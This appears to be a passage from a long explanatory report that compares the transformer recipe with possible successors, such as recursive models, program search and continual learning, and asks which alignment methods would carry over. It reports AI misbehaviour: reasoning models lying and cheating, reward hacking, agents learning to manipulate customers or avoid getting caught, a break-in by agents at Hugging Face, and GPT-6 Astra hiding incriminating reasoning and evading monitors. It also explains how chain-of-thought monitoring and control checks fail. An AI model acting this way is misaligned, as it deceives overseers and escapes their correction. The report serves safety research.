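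Sutton has co-founded a separate company, Oak Lab. He thinks an agent must keep updating its approximations of the world for as long as it runs, because the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network. The published experiments on that algorithm mainly addressed a different problem, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn new things. They don't show that a large model could keep its old skills this way.

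### Small recursive models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) reuses its layers, so it can do more steps of work in sequence than it has layers. It takes in a whole puzzle grid and outputs a whole answer grid, without writing any reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took the idea from brain regions that work at different speeds. One small transformer updates a fast state z_L several times, and a second then updates a slow state z_H once:

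z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

where x is the puzzle. After a few rounds, the model reads an answer from z_H. An outer loop then feeds both states back in for another attempt, up to 16 times, and training corrects the answer after each attempt.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), is simpler. It replaces both networks with one two-layer network and drops the biological justification. The model keeps a draft answer y and a scratch state z. It updates z six times from the puzzle, y and the old z, then updates y from z, and runs this cycle three times per attempt. Each attempt therefore applies 42 layers, and 16 attempts apply 672.

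Jolicoeur-Martineau compared both models with language models of 2025 on the ARC puzzles:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Small network with a single pass | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| o3-mini-high | not public | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
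| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion (estimate) | 66.7% | 16.0% |

These are remarkable scores for such small networks, though the leading language models of 2026 score over 90% on both tests. The small models' scores also come from public puzzles. When ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles, it scored 32% and 2%, slightly below o3-mini-high's scores in the table.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* also tested which component produced the gain. Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 percentage points, even without tuning the replacement. The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing a single refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refining during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher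 than one trained with a single pass, even when both got one pass at test time.

ARC Prize also found that HRM never sees a puzzle's example pairs at test time. It gets the new grid and an identification number. During training, gradient descent on that puzzle's example pairs has to store the rule in a list of numbers attached to the ID. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the 400 puzzles in the test, without 560 others, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. So HRM learned most of what it needed from the examples for the test puzzles themselves. (The answers to the test were not in its training data.)

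TRM works the same way. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues gave a published TRM model the wrong puzzle IDs, and its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They also found that voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle contributed 10.75 of those 40 points, and that one round of recursion achieved 94% of the final accuracy.

A language model, by contrast, can use the examples straight from its prompt. TRM needs about three days of training on four H100s before it can attempt a set of puzzles, and more training before it can attempt a new one. The scores therefore come from two different ways of using the same examples. TRM's scores still show that gradient descent can extract a rule from a few grids and many altered copies of them, in a network that has not been trained on any text.

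The case for recursion itself is stronger on Sudoku. After training on 1,000 very hard puzzles and shuffled versions of them, TRM solved 87.4% of new ones and HRM solved 55.0%, while the language models in the comparison solved none. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which concentrates on Sudoku and mazes, found that looped models, including a plain transformer run in a loop, corrected more cells with each pass, while models without the loop made no such progress. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a later design that drops TRM's separate draft answer. But an ordinary Sudoku program solves such puzzles in a fraction of a second, and a current language model can write such a program.

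Nobody has shown that the advantage holds at scale. Giving TRM four layers instead of two lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting on the small dataset. *Mimir* (2026) applies a version of HRM with under 2 billion parameters to text. It classes the design as a looped transformer, so if the design succeeds, it will change the architecture within the current recipe, not replace the recipe.

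### Program search

Program search departs furthest from gradient descent. It takes a set of examples and looks for a short program that reproduces them. People can read the program, and a computer can follow its steps exactly on a new case. The search is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 20 basic operations, there are 3.2 million programs with five steps and about 10 trillion with ten. If a neural network could always narrow each step to three plausible operations, only 59,049 ten-step programs would remain. François Chollet, who created ARC, and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea to combine search and neural networks in this way.

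Ndea doesn't appear to have published a score for a system of its own. One of its researchers, Konstantin Schürholt, led the analysis of HRM. The analysis is useful, but it isn't evidence for Ndea's method.

The best public results come from systems that use a language model to write the programs. SOAR generates candidate programs, runs them on the examples, improves the promising ones, and then fine-tunes the language model on these attempts. ARC Prize reports that SOAR solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1. Another entry, by Jeremy Berman, evolves instructions in plain English instead of code. These systems are neurosymbolic, meaning they combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs, but they depend on a language model trained with the recipe to propose the programs or instructions.

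CompressARC uses no pretrained model. For each puzzle, it trains a network of 76,000 parameters from random weights to describe that puzzle in as few bits as possible. This is a practical method related to Solomonoff's preference for short programs, and it uses gradient descent to search. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card and solves about 20% of ARC-AGI-1, more than the 15.8% quoted for DeepSeek-R1. It solves about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

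Some start-ups want a language model to work with an explicit map of concepts that it can revise. Yuan Cao, the head of one such start-up, Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that a language model is like a net that always has holes, however densely you weave it. His company's example was a design for a strong, light, flexible sheet patterned on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the same thing and got a similar design, though they say they aren't qualified to judge it. Leading models also already do part of what neurosymbolic researchers want to add, because they write and test programs while they work, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3.

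### A fair comparison

Transformers have a large head start over new designs. Thousands of people have tuned them, and chip designers and programmers have made them run fast. Usually one small team tries a new design with a few settings, so the design could perform worse even if it is the better idea. Oliver Cameron, who heads the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's world models are roughly at the stage of GPT-2. If he is right, comparing them with a 2026 language model mostly measures how long people have worked on each.

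Wins at small scale are unreliable for the opposite reason. Built-in assumptions help a network most when it has little data, because they rule out wrong answers that the data can't. With more data, a general network can learn the same regularities itself, and the assumptions may even hinder it. Magic found that many of its ideas worked only in tiny models. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best entries in that year's contest, which ran on limited hardware, scored about as well on ARC-AGI-1 as those in a separate track that allowed leading language models and 1,000 times the compute. Two years later, language models had nearly solved that test.

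A better test would compare trends. Each team could use any training data, but would have to report how much compute, human-made data and practice it used. The test would then give every design the same examples and practice time on new tasks in several areas, such as unfamiliar games, handling objects, and using software from a written manual. It would score each area separately, so that a robot-control model wouldn't lose because it can't read a manual.

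The teams would run every design at several sizes, from 10^18 to 10^21 operations. Suppose a rival needs ten times as much compute as a transformer at the smallest size, but has the steeper curve from the earlier made-up example, with an exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.05. Over that range its handicap would shrink from 10× to about 3.2×. It would do worse than the transformer at every size tested but still be the more promising design. The teams should also predict the result of a 10^24-operation run before carrying it out, to check that the trend continues.

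To allow for unequal tuning, each team would get the same budget for trying settings and would publish its best score after 1, 10 and 100 tries. The transformer's score should barely improve, because its starting settings already reflect years of work. A rival that is still improving after 100 tries would probably improve further with more tuning. At the price used earlier for Grok 4's compute, 100 tries at 10^21 operations each would cost about $100,000, and the final run about a million dollars. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence could easily afford that.

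### What experts and investors think

In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Most of them were academics, and they answered before the results of 2025 and 2026. Someone who expects the recipe to need one addition, such as continual learning, could also give the same answer as someone who wants to abandon it.

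LeCun wants to abandon the recipe, at least as a route to human-level AI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still called large language models a dead end in July 2026. Sutton estimates that large language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Hassabis is more favourable to scaling and thinks the odds that big ideas are missing are about even. Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic still expect language models to go a long way, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. All of them know the field well, but they also lead or work for companies that would gain if they were right. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures, which suggests that even a company committed to scaling wants to look for alternatives.

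Investors have put large sums into the alternatives. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, and Ineffable Intelligence raised over $1 billion and was worth $5 billion by September 2026. This funding is evidence only of what investors believe, and fairly weak evidence, because a $5 billion valuation makes sense for a company with a 1% chance of being worth $500 billion. An investor can therefore back Ineffable while expecting it to fail. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money.

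## Which alignment methods depend on the recipe

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. Most of the methods in use in 2026 were developed for language models, so some could be useless for AI systems with a new design. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this risk is not a reason to delay alignment research.

He was interested in what he called "prosaic" AI, which can do what people do but is built with known techniques and no new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance that developers would build it at over 10%. If powerful AI came soon, it would more likely be prosaic, since there would be less time for new ideas. An hour of alignment work would also be worth more in that case, perhaps ten times as much as if AI took longer than 15 years. He expected any other kind of powerful AI to share many techniques with prosaic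 AI, so some of the work would carry over.

Christiano also argued that the risk of guessing wrong reduces the value of early work by a limited amount. Suppose the right alignment method depends on an unknown detail of future AI, with four equally likely possibilities, and work on one is useless for the others. A researcher who picks one today has a one in four chance of being right, so waiting until the detail is known would make each hour of work at most four times as useful. Waiting would still be a poor choice if it used up most of the available time.

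The argument has held up well, since language models gave researchers years of practice on real systems. But Christiano expected prosaic AI to learn mainly by reinforcement learning, and he worried that nobody knew how to turn human wishes into a reward. Pretraining on human text let developers avoid much of that problem, and several of their current alignment methods depend on such pretraining.

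### Dispositions learned from text

A base model is trained on millions of examples of people being helpful, honest, rude and deceitful. Post-training makes it behave consistently like one kind of character, a helpful assistant. Developers don't have to define honesty in code, because the model has already learned the concept from those examples.

Adam Marblestone told Transformer that the values in human text mostly average out to something "normal-ish", which developers can adjust fairly easily. He thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising models trained on people's writing rather than agents that learn from a blank slate.

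In *Foom & Doom 2*, the sequel to his 2025 essay, Steven Byrnes explains why this works. If the next word in a training text is "sorry", pretraining makes the model more likely to write "sorry" in the same situation, so an observation turns directly into behaviour. By contrast, a person who hears an apology may or may not start apologising, depending on what she wants. A language model therefore picks up people's habits along with their skills, without needing a desire to imitate them.

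So this method works only if most of the model's behaviour comes from human text. Heavier reinforcement learning can weaken the method without any new architecture. Byrnes shows this with a diagram, to which we can add made-up numbers. Suppose 60% of a base model's behaviour is kind and stays kind, 5% is kind only while kindness benefits the model, and 35% is rude or incoherent. Preference training removes the 35%, but the people rating the answers can't tell the two sorts of kindness apart. The two sorts then make up 92% and 8% of the model's behaviour, the same 12 to 1 ratio as before.

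RLVR then rewards whatever succeeds. Suppose that dropping kindness when it gets in the way doubles the success rate, and that each round of training favours behaviour in proportion to its success. The ratio of real to conditional kindness then halves to 6 to 1 after one round, and after four rounds conditional kindness is more common. Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did. Some of that came from faulty training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Developers can fix those tasks, but he doubts that they can remove the effect entirely.

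The newest evidence is more encouraging because it includes a large gain in capability that didn't come with worse behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI credits improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't say how much each contributed.

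The effects of pretraining data also seem harder to undo than those of post-training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, which found that filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data was the strongest current defence against people who retrain a model for harmful purposes. By contrast, Jack Morris turned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b back into something like a base model by training it on a small collection of web text. The filtering study concerns dangerous knowledge rather than values, so the comparison is loose. If the same pattern holds for values, developers who change the pretraining data have more influence than those who only adjust post-training.

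An agent like AlphaZero, which learns only from its own experience, would inherit no dispositions from people at all.

### Training on preferences

In preference training, the judge that scores the model's answers can be a network trained on people's choices, as in RLHF, or a language model that applies written principles. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. For an answer y to a question x, the model then maximises the average of

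r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the judge's score, π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

so training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its score. Suppose the original model gives a helpful answer 10% of the time and a rambling one 90% of the time. If the helpful answer scores 3 points more and β is 1, its probability rises to 69%. A bizarre answer that started at one in 10^20 and gets the same score as the helpful one stays below one in 10^18, even if the judge was wrong to like it.

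The method therefore relies on a pretrained model that already gives good answers fairly often. If π₀ is a network with random weights, staying close to it means producing noise. A developer could drop the penalty, but then training would strongly favor any output the judge overrates. Byrnes notes that when this happens to a language model, the result is usually harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" repeated. He expects a more capable reinforcement learner to find plans that work but that nobody wanted.

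Preference training also assumes that the model stops learning afterwards. The abstract of the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) gives post-training from feedback as an example of a technique designed for a single static base model. Developers would have to repeat it for a model that kept learning, and a judge trained on the model's older answers might not assess its newer answers correctly.

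### Reading the chain of thought

Developers can also look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a unique but imperfect and perhaps fragile opportunity, and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. In a typical set-up, one frontier model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute.

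A transformer has to write out its reasoning when a problem needs more steps than it has layers (about 100 in modern frontier models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*). Pretraining on human text makes that reasoning mostly readable. Alignment methods that rely on reading this reasoning therefore need a model that has to write in order to think, and whose writing reflects what it is doing.

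A model's written reasoning was never a full record of how it reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full reasoning. Nobody has published an explanation. In other tests, the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

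Monitoring seems to be getting less reliable. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little ability to shape their reasoning text on request, which made the text more trustworthy. By September, OpenAI's Astra was better than Sol at shaping its reasoning text and less likely to write down incriminating information. Astra's model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes "a substantial decrease" in monitorability. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid its monitors in tests, the model sometimes succeeded.

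This decrease makes the good news about Astra's behaviour less certain. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious violations but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags for the same conduct. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but flag counts are hard to compare across models when the monitor works less well on one of them.

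In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes by measuring how well models solve problems without writing anything and how well they control what they write. Improvement in either should make monitoring harder, though the researchers call both measures imperfect. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining did better without written reasoning. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.2, and Gopher's 2.00 to 7.4. Some architectural changes also improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase models' control over what they write.

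Pretraining is designed to lower loss, so the recipe undermines monitoring as it improves at that objective, even if nobody changes the design. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they scale up. AISI reached a similar conclusion in December from its own pre-release tests, which indicate that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

A new architecture could speed this up. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), published the day Astra came out, discusses a report in The Information that the model uses a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. In such a "recurrent" design, the model can feed the vector from its last layer back into its first layer without turning it into a word. If a 100-layer model makes five passes before writing a token, it runs 500 layers of computation without producing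 any text to monitor. A 5,120-number vector, the size used in the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, could carry up to 82,000 bits per pass at 16 bits per number, compared with at most 18 bits for one of that model's tokens. Nobody yet knows how to read such vectors reliably.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). OpenAI's safety overview doesn't discuss the architecture, so outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's lower monitorability comes from recurrence and how much from better pretraining or more reinforcement learning.

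Some of the designs meant to replace the recipe do their reasoning in a form people can't read. The Tiny Recursive Model can apply 672 layers without producing any text, and V-JEPA 2 plans a robot's movements entirely in vectors. Program search, by contrast, outputs a program that people can read and run. If program search ever scaled, a change of recipe could make a system's reasoning easier to inspect.

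### Interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers try to read a network's internal activity directly. Their simplest tool is a linear probe, like those used to find the board in the Othello model. A probe takes the vector h at some layer and computes a score w · h, where w is trained so that the score is high when some fact holds. Other tools split h into a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers work out what each direction means from the texts that activate it.

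Any neural network has internal activity to examine, so the general approach should still work if another kind of neural network replaces the transformer. For example, the curvature method that Merullo and colleagues used to remove memorised text from a language model also worked on an image classifier. But the method needs gradients, so it wouldn't work on a learner that has none.

The tools' results are much less portable. A probe is fitted to one layer of one set of weights. Suppose a model represents "this request is dangerous" along the direction (1, 0), and a probe reads that direction. If further training moves the representation to (0.6, 0.8), the probe picks up 60% of the signal. If it moves to (0, 1), the probe picks up none of it, even though the model detects danger as well as before. In a recurrent model, the same layer might also represent different things on different rounds.

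Researchers can retrain a probe if they have labelled examples, but they must also guess how the network organises information. In the Othello model, linear probes failed until researchers looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. These guesses are easier with language models, because much of what they represent corresponds to words people use. A system that learned from video or from its own experience might use categories that nobody has named.

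Greenblatt, in a comment on Byrnes's essay, said that interpretability could transfer straightforwardly to a different kind of AI. Byrnes doubts that it would be enough on its own. A summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the 2026 revision of his introductory series, lists scale, continual learning and competitive pressure as unsolved obstacles. The two views are compatible, because a tool could transfer but still be ready too late if adapting it takes a year and the system changes every week.

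### Testing a frozen model

Before release, developers and outside evaluators test a model in many situations and record what it does. An automated tool called Petri can run thousands of scenarios. Every released copy has the same weights as the tested model, so the results apply to all copies, apart from the effects of different prompts. Safety work also comes last in development. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage", which safety work loses when a model keeps learning after release.

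Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical programming assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. The same weights produce its refusals and store its skills, so learning during deployment can overwrite either. In real models, researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can weaken safety training.

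The pace of updates matters too. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has updated its Composer model as often as every five hours, using data from real coding sessions. If a full set of safety tests took two weeks, the company would have released 67 new versions by the time the results came in. Even a small risk per update adds up. If each update had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking an important safeguard, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such failure within a year would be about 83%. (The risk is invented, but 1,752 updates a year follows from the five-hour interval.)

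Work can also reward the wrong habits. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares learning on the job to an extra stage of post-training that developers didn't design. People paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent rewarded for sales might learn to manipulate customers. An agent may also change its goals by thinking about them. If helpfulness and honesty conflict, it might decide that one always outranks the other, and if it has a lasting memory, it would carry that conclusion into its next task.

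Testing the updated model periodically would help, but it takes a lot of resources, and a model that keeps facing the same tests may adapt to them. Evaluators would also struggle to recreate months of an agent's memories before release, mainly because real memories form chains in which one event leads to the next, and these are hard to fake.

If an agent saves what it learns as written notes, developers can read, filter or delete them, which they can't do with weight changes. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* therefore favours research that makes written memory more competitive with weight updates. It also recommends training that makes the assistant character harder to override. One proposal would give the model a small amount of this training every day before it is used again.

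### Forecasts and thresholds based on compute

Training compute is easier to measure than ability, and within one family of models it predicts ability fairly well. Forecasters use it to estimate when new abilities will appear, and lawmakers use it to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26.

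A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to a model's capabilities over time, even if the recipe stays the same. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, within about two years a developer can use a tenth of the compute to match a model that was just over the EU's threshold. If Magic's claimed 50-fold saving holds up, one new training method could have the same effect at once.

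A different learning algorithm could make the threshold irrelevant. Byrnes expects human-level AI to need about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10^22 operations, which is 500 times below the EU's threshold and 5,000 times below California's. At the price used earlier for Grok 4's compute, that would cost about $20,000. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such a training run would also cover many harmless projects, since Chinchilla used 30 times as much compute in 2022. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of people or groups could train such a system, so he thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew about every large data centre.

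Byrnes also worries that campaigns against AI concentrate on language models. Researchers who want to replace them can then present their own work as the safer option, though he considers it the most dangerous kind.

According to the newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI suggested in November 2026 using a different measure, perplexity, to pace AI development. The company published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and asked others to do the same. Perplexity would register a more efficient training method, because it measures how well a model predicts text rather than how much compute was used to train it. But it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, and it can't be applied to an agent that doesn't predict text. As a safeguard, it therefore depends on the recipe even more than a compute threshold does.

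### Byrnes's case that a successor would be harder to align

*Foom & Doom 2* considers an AI that lacks most of these supports. Byrnes expects the successor to language models to be more like MuZero than like a language model. It would learn how the world works, use that knowledge to plan, and choose plans that its learned value function rates highly. Rewards would shape that value function throughout its life, and it would never learn by imitating human text as a language model does in pretraining.

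Such a system could understand people very well without caring about them. In Byrnes's example, a woman who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but that knowledge makes her join the queue only if she already wants some. Most people also feel a pull to fit in with others, which Byrnes attributes to drives built into the human brain. Without some equivalent of these drives in its reward function, he expects an AI to treat people as one more mechanism to exploit, and to act kindly only while that is useful.

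Nobody knows how to write that reward function. A language model can interpret a vague request sensibly because it was trained on examples of how people respond to such requests. A reward function is code, and the AI learns to pursue something close to what the code literally rewards. One program that was rewarded for not losing at Tetris paused the game forever. Rewards also come only after the AI has acted, so they can correct most mistakes the next time, but not one in which the AI carries out a plan to change the reward function itself.

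A popular idea for controlling strong AI is to have weaker, trusted AIs check its work. Byrnes doubts that this would work with a system that never stops learning. Suppose such a system has spent six months building a start-up and makes a surprising decision. The checker can't judge that decision without knowing what the other system learned over those months, so checking one decision in a thousand could take almost as much work as redoing the project. Learning the same new ideas might also change the checker's own goals.

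One reply to Byrnes comes from experience with current agents. Liron Shapira, who interviewed him in early 2026, had expected that even a simple task might lead a capable AI to pursue its goal without limit, but he found that Claude Code does the job and waits for the next instruction. Byrnes accepts the observation but thinks it applies to language models and not to their successor. Agents' behaviour since then has also been less reassuring. AISI points to incidents in which agents didn't behave as intended, including one during its own tests and a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

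Greenblatt disputes that there is a sharp break between the two kinds of AI. He thinks developers could move gradually from language models to something like MuZero, perhaps by using a language model as one part of the new system. If so, preference training, interpretability and ways of limiting what an AI can do would mostly still apply, and researchers could adapt them to early, weaker versions. Developers have a strong reason to keep using human text, because training on it makes the first successes common enough to reinforce. An agent built that way would start with human-like dispositions, though years of reinforcement learning might weaken them.

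Aligned language models might also help align their successor. Some alignment researchers think that AIs with important limitations could greatly speed up ordinary safety research. Language models already write code and run experiments, and Claude supplied key steps in the Riemann proof. But a computer could check that proof line by line, and there is no equivalent check that a reward function is safe. A model could produce a thousand plausible proposals, and people would still have the hard task of telling which ones would work.

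Byrnes also objects that language models capable enough to solve the problem would probably invent the more dangerous successor, unless they were wiser and better at cooperating than people are. He thinks developers could only make them that capable by adding much more reinforcement learning and open-ended learning, which would remove the reasons language models are fairly safe today.

Byrnes doesn't consider the problem hopeless, because human brains also learn from rewards and most people aren't ruthless. He guesses that the part of the brain's reward system behind compassion and respect for norms would fit into a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. Evolution could shape human wants only indirectly, whereas programmers will be able to write an AI's reward function themselves.

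His argument is strongest for an agent that never learns from human text, and it weakens as more of the system's behaviour comes from people. It also depends on the claim that imitation explains nearly all of a language model's good conduct. Nobody has measured how much of that conduct imitation explains, and the share may already be shrinking.

### What would carry over

The effect of a change depends on which part of the recipe goes. The table considers three possible successors.

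| Method | Recurrent transformer trained on text | Language model that keeps learning | Agent that never learns from human text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispositions from text | Remain | May drift | Missing |
| Preference training | Works as before | Needs repeating | Has no good starting model |
| Reading the chain of thought | Reveals less | Works if reasoning and memory stay in words | May have nothing to read |
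| Interpretability tools | Need adapting | Need frequent retraining | Need rebuilding |
| Testing before release | Works as before | Goes out of date | Goes out of date if it keeps learning |
| Compute thresholds | Work as before | Miss later learning | Could miss the system entirely |

Some work, such as reward design, would help in all three cases. Developers already use rewards to train language models, and would rely on them far more with an agent that learns from scratch. An agent rewarded only for its behaviour may learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid doing harm. Byrnes is studying rewards that depend on what a system is thinking as well as what it does, but he hasn't yet produced a reward function that solves the problem. The same problem arises in RLVR, where a model trained with a faulty checker learns to cheat.

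Evaluation methods should also remain useful, even if particular tests don't. Evaluators will still need tasks that the system hasn't practised, fair comparisons between versions, and estimates of how many violations their monitors miss. They can estimate the number missed by testing a monitor on records whose violations they already know. They would have to replace the one large round of tests before release with continual sampling afterwards.

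Containment depends least on how a system learned. It means running the system on isolated computers, giving it only the permissions its task requires, recording its actions and keeping the ability to shut it down. For Astra, OpenAI tightened isolation, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored everything it did internally. These measures would also work on a MuZero-like agent, but would be harder to keep up if the agent had to learn from long experience in the outside world. They also don't protect anyone from a group that doesn't use them, which matters more if training costs only $20,000.

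### Dividing the effort

How much work should go into the current recipe, and how much into a possible successor? Suppose there are 100 researchers, x of whom work on the recipe. The probability that a successor replaces the recipe before the most dangerous systems arrive is p. Suppose also that progress on each problem grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, so doubling progress takes four times as many people. The expected useful progress is

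(1 − p) · √x + p · √(100 − x)

and the best split satisfies

x / (100 − x) = ((1 − p) / p)²

| Chance of a successor in time | Researchers on the recipe | Researchers on the successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99 | 1 |
| 25% | 90 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 75% | 10 | 90 |

The Lindy estimate in the discussion of timing gave a 25% chance of another advance as large as the transformer within three years. If such an advance would make current methods obsolete, that chance would justify having ten researchers in a hundred work on the recipe's successor. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people in AI safety think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If 95 of the 100 work on the current recipe, the next person to join should work on the successor whenever its probability is above about 19%.

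The best plan changes if some work applies to both the recipe and its successor. Suppose an hour spent on evaluation methods or containment is 70% as useful as an hour of specialised work, whichever kind of AI arrives. With a 25% chance of a successor, the best plan puts about 69 researchers on this shared work, 31 on the recipe and none on the successor alone. Expected progress rises by only about 6%, but the plan does much better if the successor arrives. In this model, shared work is worth including as long as it is more than half as useful as specialised work.

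The square root is an assumption, and so is treating both problems as equally serious and equally easy to study in advance. Readers would give the successor more weight if they share Byrnes's view of the danger, and less if they think researchers can do little about a system that doesn't exist yet. The disagreement over whether language models would help align the successor matters even more. If an aligned language model would make that much easier, today's work on the recipe helps in both cases, and most of those 90 researchers are already doing shared work.
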